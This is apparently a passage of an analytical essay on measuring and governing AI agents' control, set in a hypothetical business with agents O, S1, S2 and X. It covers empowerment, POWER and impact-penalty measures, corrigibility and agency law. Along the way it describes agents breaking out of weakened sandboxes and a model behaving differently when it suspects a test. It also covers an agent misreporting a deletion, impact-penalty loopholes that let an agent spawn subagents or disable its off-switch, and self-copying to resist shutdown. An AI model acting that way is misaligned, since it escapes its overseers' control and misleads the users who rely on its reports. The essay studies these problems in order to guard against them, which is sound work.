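This count treats every helper as equally willing. Frank and Bishop instead give each step a weight and look for the route with the lowest total. That route isn't always the shortest. For example, people exchanging information about software pirates would avoid a short route through the software publishers' own trade association. Frank and Bishop based their weights on difficulty because they thought finding the most probable route would take too much computation. If the steps are independent, however, it can be found easily by giving a step with probability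 p a weight of −log p. Adding these weights corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the route with the lowest total is also the most probable.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that S2 opens the backup and a 50% chance that it then sends O the key. O then has a 0.5% chance of getting the key. If O and S1 would each pass it on one time in ten, X's chance of getting it is 0.005%, or one in 20,000. That makes X a minor concern, unlike S2. But agents that run on the same language model may not act independently. Whatever leads one to help could lead the others to help too, so X's chance of getting the key could be much higher.

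Another reply is to assume that the other parties behave as specified, as Miller's BA does for some of them. Miller and Shapiro object that an analysis based only on the arrangement of permissions treats every program as hostile, including programs written to enforce limits. Suppose O could pay only through a program that accepts invoices matching a purchase order. The program would have access to the whole wallet, but O could reach only the amounts on those invoices, provided O couldn't write purchase orders itself.

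This reply is convincing for a short program that somebody can check line by line, but much weaker for a language model. An instruction telling S2 to leave the backup alone might work nearly every time, yet nobody can verify it the way they can verify the payment program. It seems reasonable to rely on ordinary programs that enforce limits, and to assume that an agent might do anything its access allows. On that basis, S2 controls the $100,000, at least in the sense that nothing outside S2 stops it from taking the money.

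### How agents use excess access

Researchers have started to measure how much unnecessary access agents have and how often they overstep. In Veski and colleagues' system, for example, most of the permissions granted were unnecessary. Rashidi describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. Users routinely had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and having it stop constantly for approval.

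Some developers try to limit agents with lists of forbidden commands. Rashidi reports that in a test of 1,709 such lists from the code-sharing site GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A graph of Harbour's agents could therefore omit an arrow for access that an agent still has on the machine.

Bishop calls a model "safe" if a right can't leak in it, and a real system "secure" only if it correctly implements a safe model. Rashidi confirmed four security flaws, since fixed, in software that agents use or run on. One could have exposed a user's secret keys before the user agreed to trust a project.

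Agents also overstep when nobody is attacking them. One study in Rashidi's survey found that agents took harmless actions outside their task at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. None of the survey's papers on access control addressed this behaviour.

In a test closer to S2's situation, Anthropic placed its Claude Mythos 5.2 model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep an agent away from everything outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is available to all users with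 extra safeguards, so the result may matter well beyond the organisations that can use Mythos.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a big improvement in behaviour, but it doesn't mean the newer model could reach less. A weak sandbox leaves a way out even if the agent seldom uses it. Zhou and Zhang recommend testing both what an agent does and which unauthorised effects remain possible. For Harbour, a better-behaved model would make S2 less likely to open the backup, while moving the backup out of S2's reach would remove this route whatever model S2 runs on.

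If each task independently carried a 3.1% risk of overstepping, an agent would have about an even chance of overstepping at least once in 22 tasks. At a 39% risk per task, the chance would be 63% after two tasks.

The rate in ordinary work may be much lower, because Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose. But it could be higher if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

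## Measuring control by what an agent can bring about

A map of an agent's reach shows which resources the agent could affect, but not how much its choices affect them. Two groups of researchers have proposed ways to measure this, one in artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in simulated organisms) and one in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). By their measures, an agent controls a resource to the extent that what happens to the resource depends on what the agent does, regardless of whose key moves the money or whether anybody gave permission.

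### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one measure that would apply equally to sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and money in a person's bank account. What these have in common is that more of them means more options. Their measure, empowerment, is the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later:

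E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions starting now, and S is the sensor reading n steps later. p(a) is the probability that the agent picks sequence a. I(A; S) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that the reading provides about the actions. It equals H(S) − H(S|A), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading before the actions are known and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. "Max" means using the p(a) that makes I(A; S) largest, so empowerment measures what an agent could do, even if it never does it.

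If every action has one certain result, H(S|A) is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, show that the formula then reduces to log₂ of the number of distinguishable results. Suppose O must pay exactly one of four suppliers, which gives it log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If S2 must also pay exactly one of four other suppliers and always follows O's orders, O can bring about 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, which is 4 bits.

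If S2 obeys only sometimes, O's empowerment depends on what S2 does the rest of the time. Let q be the probability that S2 obeys. If S2 otherwise pays nobody, a missing payment shows that the order failed, and S2 adds 2q bits. If S2 otherwise picks one of its four suppliers at random, a payment is weaker evidence of the order. S2 then pays the right supplier with probability q + (1 − q)/4 and each of the other three with probability (1 − q)/4, and it adds 2 bits minus the entropy of these four probabilities. At q = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.625 for the right supplier and 0.125 for each of the others, so the entropy is 1.55 bits and S2 adds 0.45 bits.

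| How often S2 obeys | O's bits if S2 otherwise pays nobody | O's bits if S2 otherwise pays at random |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 4 | 4 |
| 90% of the time | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Half the time | 3 | 2.45 |
| Never | 2 | 2 |

Bits are a poor measure of how much money an agent controls, though. O can pay any whole number of dollars from 0 to 5,000, which gives it 12.3 bits. If S2 took the master key and obeyed O, O could pay up to $100,000 and would have 16.6 bits. O would control 20 times as much money, but its empowerment would rise by only 35%. The measure counts a choice between paying $1 and $2 the same as a choice between paying $1 and $100,000.

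Another difficulty is that Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent itself can sense. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that you can make a particular neuron fire, although you will never know it. If O couldn't see Harbour's balance or any sign of S2's payments, those payments would add nothing to O's empowerment. Someone checking up on O would want to measure its effect on the wallet whether or not O can see it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows for this by treating the choice of sensor as a choice of which parts of the future to include.

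O may also be unaware of what it could do. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If O doesn't know that S2 can read the backup, its subjective empowerment stays at 12.3 bits. Objective empowerment is safer to use for oversight, since O might find out at any time.

### POWER and the value of options

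Some options are useless. For example, O might be able to choose among 1,024 wordings for the note attached to a payment, which is 10 bits, but have no say in who gets the money. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant built to maximise a person's empowerment can prefer an interface that gives the person wide influence over irrelevant details to one that would let them achieve any of their goals.

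Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the ability to achieve a range of goals instead. They call their measure POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state. R is a reward function, which represents a goal by giving every state a score. The formula averages over a distribution of reward functions that the analyst chooses. γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount rate, so a reward one step later is worth γ times as much. V* is the largest total of discounted rewards the agent could expect to collect from s if R were its goal. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 by turning it into something like an average per step.

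Suppose the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With n such states to choose from, POWER is n/(n + 1), so O has 0.80 with its four outcomes and 0.94 with the sixteen it has when S2 is obedient.

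A disobedient S2 can leave O worse off than having no S2. If S2 always pays at random, O can choose only among four gambles, and O's POWER falls to about 0.65. O's empowerment is still 2 bits, because its own payments are as distinguishable as before.

POWER depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be shut down, the shutdown state has the most POWER. More generally, they prove that if one state's options include a copy of another's, and the scores are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the state with more options has more POWER at least as often as it has less. That supports comparisons such as "O has more power with S2 than without it", but an exact figure still requires deciding which goals matter.

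Similar measures can show how much control a person has through an agent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use one called individual power. For each possible goal, C is the probability that the person would achieve it if they pursued it, given how the agent behaves. Individual power is log₂ of the sum of C^ζ over all the goals, where ζ is at least 1 and sets how heavily unreliability counts. If Ines could get any of sixteen payments made through O with certainty, she would have 4 bits of individual power. If each attempt worked half the time and ζ were 2, she would have 2 bits.

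If O matched each of Ines's goals to a different wrong payment, she would never get what she wanted. An observer could still work out her goal from the payment, so the mutual information between goal and payment would stay at 4 bits. In simulated random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment, individual power and this mutual information were correlated, but that these measures ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

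### Whose power does a penalty count?

If designers can measure an agent's power, they can also penalise the agent for gaining it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a method called attainable utility preservation. The designer lists some auxiliary goals, which needn't have anything to do with the agent's task, and the agent pays a penalty for any action that changes its ability to achieve them:

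PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing, and Σ adds up the differences over all the goals. The agent then maximises this reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the agent's real task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. SCALE is the total reward the agent could get on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and dividing by it makes the units of reward irrelevant. If O copied the master key, it could do far more for any goal that requires money, so the penalty would be large.

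The penalty applies to gains as well as losses to discourage agents from escaping shutdown. An agent about to be switched off can achieve very little by waiting, so escaping would increase what it could achieve, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore that increase. In tests on small grids, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to make agents avoid side effects such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. One version still disabled its off-switch because it compared acting with doing nothing for only a single step, and the shutdown came later than that.

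Armstrong describes a more basic gap in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). A robot on a grid gets a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. It gets a penalty if it comes closer to a red button than it was at the start, because it could then press the red button sooner. The short route to the blue button passes the red one, so the robot has to take a long detour. But it can build a second robot and send that one by the short route. The penalty stays at zero because the formula covers only how soon the first robot could press the red button, and the first robot hasn't moved.

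The trick fails if the second robot takes orders from the first. If the first robot could make the second one press the red button by shouting "go south", the formula would count that as the first robot's own power. The penalty therefore includes a subagent's power only if the subagent is obedient. If O started an S2 that had access to the master key but ignored O, O's penalty wouldn't change.

How free the second robot is depends on what the formula compares the first robot's actions with. If it compares them with a world in which the first robot never did anything, the second robot can go right up to the red button but can't press it without triggering the penalty. Similarly, S2 could keep the master key indefinitely as long as it left the money alone. If the formula compares each action with doing nothing for the current step only, even that limit disappears. The first robot programs the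 second to wait two turns and then do as it pleases, and from then on does nothing itself. The formula is then comparing doing nothing with doing nothing, so the penalty is always zero.

The obvious repair is to add the subagent's power to its creator's, but Armstrong objects that this first requires defining a subagent. The robot could instead roll a boulder down the corridor, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could do if it decided to turn south, because a boulder can't make decisions. This objection seems weaker for software like Harbour's, where a log can record that O started S2. But a log wouldn't cover an outside agent that O had hired or persuaded.

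A commenter on Armstrong's post considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing, so that the agent would have to keep the attainable rewards low no matter who had raised them. But the commenter noted that this would give the agent a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals.

Another proposal replaces the auxiliary goals with the agent's own goal. A powerful helper is useful to the agent mainly because it serves that goal, so building one should count as a gain. But the agent can hide the gain by programming the helper to waste a turn if it is finished on schedule and to start immediately if it is finished a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing for a turn then lead to the same expected reward, so there is no difference to penalise.

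The commenters also disagreed about whether the problem is one of responsibility. One gave the example of a couple whose son Carl breaks a vase. Who is to blame depends on Carl's age and much else, and the commenter expected a robust measure of impact to need similar detail. Another replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. For Harbour, the first view is more convincing, at least for agents that can start other agents, because the formula gives different totals for the same money depending on whose power it includes.

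More recent work has focused on other weaknesses. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that the original method requires knowing the best possible result for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to set λ, and can't guarantee a limit on how often things go wrong. The paper's method accepts any scoring function and adjusts λ as the agent runs. A designer could write a scoring function that covers subagents, but would still have to decide which ones to include.

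### Correction and retained authority

Designers can restrict which subagents an agent may create instead of measuring the subagents' power. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its designers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. They want a corrigible system to create other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands. They examine several ways to make an agent shut down at the press of a button without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press, but none demonstrably meets all their requirements.

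The condition on new agents closes a loophole. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* mentions that a digital agent could resist shutdown by copying itself to new servers. An agent could also accept its own shutdown and leave a copy running.

An agent can obey its creator without accepting correction from people. S2 could follow every order from O and ignore Ines. O would then have its full 4 bits of control over S2, and Ines might have none except through O.

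In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) classifies agents by whether they have a mandate, a record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf that the principal creates and can revoke. An agent is delegated while its mandate is in force and autonomous otherwise, regardless of where its goals came from. Delegation ends if the principal hands over a goal completely and keeps no authority over how the agent pursues it. If one agent builds another and keeps no authority over it, the new agent is autonomous from the start. Ferreira hasn't tested this theory empirically.

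By this definition, a self-driving car is a delegated agent if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Ferreira also separates the mandate from ownership. Revoking a mandate ends an agent's authority to act for someone, while shutting the agent down stops it from running. Different parties may have these powers. For example, P might be able to switch O off while only Harbour can withdraw O's mandate. If an agent has no mandate, Ferreira assigns responsibility for it to its owner.

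Retained authority is a right, so someone can hold it without having effective power over a decision, which economists call real authority. For example, an agent may ignore a revocation. Ferreira's test is therefore better for identifying whom an agent acts for than for predicting whether anyone can stop it.

### O's control when S2 obeys, ignores or outlives it

The tests give different answers for O depending on how S2 behaves.

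| Test | S2 obeys O | S2 ignores O | S2 keeps running after O stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | O's total includes what S2 can do | O has only its own options | O has none, and S2 keeps its own |
| Power penalty on O | Includes S2's power | Omits S2's power | Omits S2's power |
| Corrigibility | Met if S2 also stops when Ines orders it to | Met if S2 still stops when Ines orders it to | Met if S2 still stops when Ines orders it to |
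| Retained authority | S2 is delegated if someone can revoke its mandate | The same | S2 is delegated only if someone other than O can revoke its mandate |

If S2 ignores O, empowerment and retained authority can give opposite results. O can't bring anything about through S2, but S2 may still be acting under a mandate that Harbour can revoke. In Ferreira's terms, S2 would then be a delegated agent exceeding its authority, and its disobedience wouldn't make it autonomous.

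O might also be able to switch S2 off. At any given moment, that is a choice between two outcomes, so it counts for at most one bit, less than the choice among four suppliers. Comparing bits would badly undervalue this power, which could easily be the most important one to someone trying to protect $100,000.

Suppose Ines shuts O down and forgets about S2, which still has its cloud login. If Harbour had recorded S2's power only as part of O's, its records would show no risk, although S2 could still open the backup. S2 remains Harbour's delegated agent if Ines can revoke its mandate. But if only O could revoke it, nobody can now, and S2 has become autonomous. Responsibility would then pass to S2's owner, presumably Harbour, which might not know that S2 was still running.

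Quay's position with X is almost the reverse. X is still Quay's delegated agent if Quay can revoke X's mandate, but revoking it wouldn't give Quay the key to the $800.

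## Agency law and the right to direct another's acts

Quay has no key to X's wallet, but it may still have the right to tell X what to do with the money. Agency law, the rules about people who act for others, depends on this kind of right. Under these rules, a company can owe money on a deal that its agent made and its managers never saw.

American agency law comes mostly from state court decisions. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practising lawyers, has summarised it in three Restatements of Agency, the first published in 1933. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how strongly the series has shaped legal writing about agency. Courts and legislatures widely treat the third Restatement as authoritative, although it isn't a statute.

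Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), the principal and the agent must both agree to the arrangement, and the agent must act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. A right of control is enough, even if the principal never uses it. A shop owner who gives her manager no instructions for a month is still the principal, as long as she can check the work, give new instructions or end the arrangement. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the official comment that lists these powers. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out that, according to the same comment, control is always incomplete, because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

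Paying for someone's work doesn't by itself create a right to control it. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (2006), describes a case in which a company paid $8,000 to sponsor a website. The website's operator published an email accusing a woman of owning paintings looted in the Second World War, and she sued both the operator and the sponsor. All the judges agreed that the sponsor wasn't liable for the operator's actions, even though it hoped to benefit from the sponsorship, because the agreement gave it no control over what the operator published. DeMott, who led the drafting of the third Restatement, considers the basic rules similar across common-law countries.

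The rules are easiest to follow if we first imagine that Harbour's agents and X are people doing the same jobs.

### What an agent may do, and what outsiders may believe

An agent has actual authority for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants it done. The instructions needn't cover every detail. Desai and Riedl imagine a manager who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant a document that has to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the Postal Service $75. The assistant probably had what lawyers call implied authority to choose FedEx, because the job was urgent and the manager hadn't mentioned cost.

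If Ines tells O to pay Harbour's suppliers, O has actual authority to settle an ordinary invoice but not to send $5,000 to a stranger, although the wallet would allow the payment. If she also tells O to stay under $2,000 a day, it has no authority to exceed that limit, even though its key still works up to $5,000. A log of accepted payments therefore doesn't show which ones Harbour authorised.

Apparent authority protects outsiders. An agent has it when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for the principal. The agent's own claims aren't enough to create it.

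In the more recent of two cases DeMott uses to show how this works, a man emailed the railway company CSX about buying old railcars for scrap. He took the railcars away, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. His own firm no longer existed, so CSX sued Recovery Express, a company that had shared its office with him and given him an email address. The court decided that the address alone didn't give CSX a good enough reason to believe he could buy railcars for Recovery Express. Otherwise, even a night watchman with a company address could make the same contracts as the president.

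In the older case, from 1917, a record company hired singers to perform beside its recordings so that audiences could compare the two. The company had told its agent to promise only fees that depended on each recital's revenue, but the agent promised unconditional fees, which were normal in the music business. The singers had no reason to suspect the unusual limit, so the company had to honour the agent's promise.

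A wallet key is a bit like the email address. A supplier that receives a payment from Harbour's wallet learns that O has some connection with Harbour, but not what O may buy. The supplier could learn much more from a signed payment mandate. If the mandate showed a limit of $1,000, the supplier couldn't reasonably believe that O was allowed to spend $5,000. But if Ines introduced O to suppliers as Harbour's buyer and didn't tell them about the limit, Harbour would be in the same position as the record company.

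Cancelling an agent's key also doesn't necessarily end its legal power to bind the principal. A principal can end actual authority at any time by telling the agent, with a few exceptions, such as a power given as security for a debt. Apparent authority lasts until the outsider can no longer reasonably believe the agent is authorized. Suppose Ines cancels O's key at noon and tells O to stop buying. At one o'clock, O orders $3,000 of packaging from a supplier that has dealt with it for months and doesn't know about the change. Payment from the wallet will fail, but Harbour may still owe the $3,000.

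Sometimes the outsider doesn't know there is a principal. A human buyer who orders goods without mentioning Harbour normally becomes a party to the contract alongside Harbour because, as Desai and Riedl explain, the seller could only have judged whether the buyer could pay. An AI agent that shops as if it were an ordinary customer also leaves the seller unaware of the principal, but the agent has no money of its own for the seller to claim.

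Glencoe's *Business and Personal Law* defines ratification as a principal's approval of an unauthorised act after the fact. Ratification can happen through conduct alone. If S1 exceeds its authority when buying a printer, and Ines starts using the printer knowing what happened, Harbour has to pay the price S1 agreed to, as if she had approved the purchase beforehand.

An employer is liable for harm that an employee causes within the scope of employment. That scope includes assigned work, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee didn't mean to serve the employer at all. For this purpose, an employee is an agent whose principal has the right to control how the agent does the work, so outside contractors often don't count. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, gives the example of someone hired to move furniture who stops to buy packing tape and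 a lottery ticket and hits a car. Only the tape was for the job, so the employer's liability could be disputed.

Suppose S2 damaged Quay's computers while looking for a missing invoice. If S2 were a clerk, Harbour would probably be liable for the damage, because the clerk was trying to do Harbour's work. Harbour probably wouldn't be liable if the clerk had broken in to steal for himself.

### When an agent appoints another agent

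An agent normally can't hand its work to somebody else. Kolt describes two exceptions from the Restatement's comments. An agent may appoint a legal subagent if it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. It may also appoint one in an emergency, when it can't reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests.

Whether O could appoint S1 therefore depends on what Ines told or showed O. If she had chosen O because it could divide work among subagents, and had set up the wallet to give them keys, O could reasonably assume she consented. If she had told O to handle every payment itself, O would have had no actual authority to appoint S1, although S1's key would still work. Harbour could then reject S1's deals, unless it had ratified them or given outsiders reason to believe S1 had authority.

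Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, a legal subagent is someone an agent appoints to do work that the agent agreed to do for the principal. The legal subagent is an agent of both and owes duties to both. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, takes this to mean that the principal's interests come before the appointing agent's. If O told S1 to hide an overspend from Ines, S1 would therefore have to refuse.

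Kolt asks whether an AI subagent should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or also to the human principal, who may know far less about it. A human subagent has a duty to report to both. The same rule could be useful to designers, because otherwise O could decide what Ines learns about S1.

O would also be responsible to Harbour for S1's conduct. If S1 carelessly paid a fake invoice, Harbour could claim the loss from O. Outsiders normally have to bring their claims against the principal instead. Under section 2351 of the California Civil Code, a lawfully appointed subagent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent isn't responsible to outsiders for the subagent's acts. If S1 properly ordered goods and Harbour refused to pay, the seller would have a claim against Harbour, not O.

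A co-agent is another agent of the same principal. For example, when a shop manager hires a cashier on the shop's behalf, both work for the shop, so they are co-agents. But if a travel agency asks a local guide to book a client's hotel, it is passing on work that it agreed to do itself, so the guide is a legal subagent.

| | S1 as O's legal subagent | S1 as O's co-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whose work S1 does | Work that O agreed to do for Harbour | Work for Harbour directly |
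| To whom S1 owes duties | O and Harbour | Harbour |
| Who answers to Harbour for S1's mistakes | S1 and O | S1, and O only for its own mistakes, such as poor supervision |
| Whom S1's authorised deals bind | Harbour | Harbour |

If O is like one of Harbour's employees, S1 is probably O's co-agent. If O is more like an outside firm that has taken over Harbour's payments, S1 is O's subagent in the legal sense. The keys and messages could be identical in both cases, so an engineer couldn't tell from them whether O was responsible for S1's mistakes.

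X would be Quay's agent, because Quay put it to work. If X had authority to accept payments, Harbour's $800 would count as paid to Quay. Quay could order X to hand over the money, and X would breach its duty by refusing. Quay's right to control X therefore connects Quay to the $800, even though Quay has no key.

X's role is less clear if S1 hired it to do something for Harbour. If the $800 was the price of Quay's goods, X was acting only for the seller. If X was supposed to book freight on Harbour's behalf and under its instructions, X might be Harbour's legal subagent as well as Quay's agent. Kolt quotes a Restatement comment that recognises this difficulty. Someone in X's position may be an agent for one side, a legal subagent, an agent for several principals or merely a supplier, and may change roles during the same dealings. A person acting for both sides of a deal would normally need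 both sides' informed consent.

### Software as a tool

Harbour's agents and X are programs, so none of these rules applies to them directly. A principal or agent must be a legal person, which includes companies and governments because they can have rights and obligations. Kleinberger (2011) states that a machine or computer program can't be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary. DeMott compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, and calls it an instrument of the person who uses it.

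If O is an instrument, it can't legally appoint S1 and can't owe Harbour anything. Harbour is using one program that starts another. DeMott reasons that when a program malfunctions, even in an unforeseen way, the user faces the same agency-law consequences as with any other faulty machine. Employers can sometimes escape responsibility for a "frolic", an employee's private detour from work, but a malfunction doesn't count as one.

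Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives. It also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the defence in 2024. Desai and Riedl worry that treating software as a person could help companies avoid liability, and Air Canada's defence shows how they might try.

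Kolt objects that older descriptions of software as merely following its programming are out of date, because AI agents can now deceive people and strategically withhold information. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with a typewriter, but it doesn't make an AI agent a legal person, because the agent still has no property from which to pay damages.

Under US law, programs can make contracts for the people who use them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as an automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing each step. DeMott notes that neither this act nor the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 counts an electronic agent as a person, and that the model law's official commentary describes it as a tool of its user.

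Under section 14 of the model law, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. A contract between S1 and X could therefore be valid even though nobody at Harbour or Quay had read it. Under the E-SIGN Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

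Somebody would therefore still have to show that S1's order was Harbour's act and that X's acceptance was Quay's. For S1, the key to Harbour's wallet and Ines's decision to deploy O would be good evidence. Quay could admit that it deployed X but deny that it had let X take payments in advance. The key to X's wallet would be weak evidence against that denial, because nobody at Quay has ever seen it.

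The model law also sometimes lets an individual cancel the result of a mistake they made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the program offered no chance to correct the mistake. The provision doesn't cover a mistake by the user's own agent, so if O ordered 1,000 boxes instead of 100, Harbour would have to rely on the ordinary law of contractual mistake.

### Should agency law apply to AI agents anyway?

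In 2024, Ball proposed combining the two approaches. AI agents would be tools, and users would be responsible for what their agents do, including any crimes the agents commit on their behalf. Users would not be responsible if an agent went wildly beyond the scope of its "employment", which would depend on the user agreement, the developer's instructions and the user's requests. For example, if a user asked an agent to book a flight and it kidnapped an airline executive's son to get a ticket, the user might not be responsible. Ball thinks that nobody can write a complete set of rules for AI agents in advance, and that courts could adapt agency law case by case, as they have for centuries.

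The exception fits badly with the idea of an AI agent as a tool, because a tool such as a typewriter has no scope of employment to exceed. It could also give developers a lot of influence over who pays, since they write the user agreement and some of the instructions that define the scope. If courts applied the frolic rule literally, a company might be liable for an AI agent that was clumsily trying to help it but not for one that pursued its own goals. Users would then have the least responsibility for the agents that most needed oversight. Ball would presumably reply that courts can work out sensible limits. They probably can, but the case for letting them do so doesn't depend on this exception.

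Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They don't want to apply it to software directly, because software can't consent to a relationship with a user and the threat of a penalty doesn't influence it as it would a person. One problem on the list is the duty of loyalty, which requires a human agent to put the principal's interests first. They found nothing equivalent in computer science's standard theory of agents, and propose making loyalty part of how developers train AI agents.

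They also argue that online shopping already has many of the necessary safeguards. An agent can't buy blueberries from a shop unless the shop cooperates, and the interface between their programs can require the agent to identify its principal and show its authority. Building a rule into software may work better than threatening to punish an agent for breaking it. But an agent that uses a browser like a person doesn't need a special interface, and Amazon v. Perplexity concerns a shopping agent that Amazon didn't want. Shops also have little reason to stop an agent from overpaying, so their cooperation protects buyers less than sellers.

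Kolt thinks agency law identifies the right problems but doubts that its usual remedies would work. A company can give a human agent a share of the profits, but an AI agent may not care about money. Training it to care could create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Better incentives also wouldn't fix the many failures that come from a lack of ability. People can't easily monitor agents that work much faster than they do, and AI monitors may have the same weaknesses as the agents they watch. Dismissing an agent may disrupt important work that depends on it, and an AI agent has no career or freedom to lose.

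Desai and Riedl reply that software may be easier to monitor than people, because developers can require it to report what it does and leave it little room to disobey. Kolt agrees that AI agents can keep detailed records automatically. But an agent's own report can be wrong. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that told a researcher it had deleted some names, when it had removed them from a file but not from the text it was working with. A separate system that records what the agent does would be more reliable than asking the agent.

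Kolt's criticism is strongest against the rules meant to keep an agent loyal. It is much weaker against the rules on contracts, which determine whom a seller can bill whether or not the agent fears punishment. Desai and Riedl object that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals and neglects these protections for outsiders.

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents aren't ready to be legal agents. One of their reasons is that agency law assumes a single principal and a single agent, whereas several companies shape an AI agent's behaviour, mostly in ways the user can't see or change.

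Human agency can also involve organisations, subagents and intermediaries, as Cheong and colleagues acknowledge. The law handles these by treating each link as a principal and an agent, and the Restatement lets several principals appoint one agent together. The provider's influence on the AI agent's reasoning is therefore a bigger difficulty than the number of companies involved. A law school also shapes how a lawyer thinks, but unlike a provider, it can't change how she thinks overnight after a client has hired her.

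They also object that AI agents can't reliably fulfil the duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. They cite an agent that revealed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than its owner made an urgent-sounding request. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email. The amount of text processed could also differ 30-fold between runs of the same model on the same coding task, which makes it hard for an agent to disclose the cost in advance.

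Human agents break these duties too, and a breach doesn't show that they weren't agents. The more serious difficulty is that a client can't sue a program for carelessness, as they could a human agent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the argument, suggests that the company offering the AI agent could sometimes be the legal agent instead. In its example, a literary agency called LitAI uses AI to pitch authors' books to publishers. The AI can't be LitAI's legal subagent, because it can't pay damages and its developer's instructions may override the author's. LitAI would therefore owe the duties itself and be responsible for everything its software did.

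This solution works when a company has agreed to represent the user, as LitAI has. It doesn't work when someone asks an airline's own AI agent to book a cheap seat, because that agent acts for the airline, not the customer. P may not have agreed to represent Harbour either. If P only supplies software and servers, it is probably not Harbour's agent.

The last objection is that an AI agent has nothing to lose, so it can't be held accountable in the usual way, and that it may be impossible to show which company caused a failure. The rules on scope of employment don't help much, because courts developed them for human problems such as drunkenness and personal motives. These are good reasons not to make the AI agent responsible, but they don't rule out making a company responsible. Cheong and colleagues themselves argue that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk.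 That could be the user, the provider or another company, depending on rules outside agency law, such as those on negligence and product liability.

### Shared control and strangers' agents

The right-of-control test works well for identifying whom a deal binds. If S1 orders goods from Quay within the limits Ines set, Harbour has to pay for them, even if Ines was asleep at the time. Quay doesn't need to know which model S1 runs on or how O divided the work. The test can also connect Quay to X's side of the deal, even if nobody knows who can open X's wallet.

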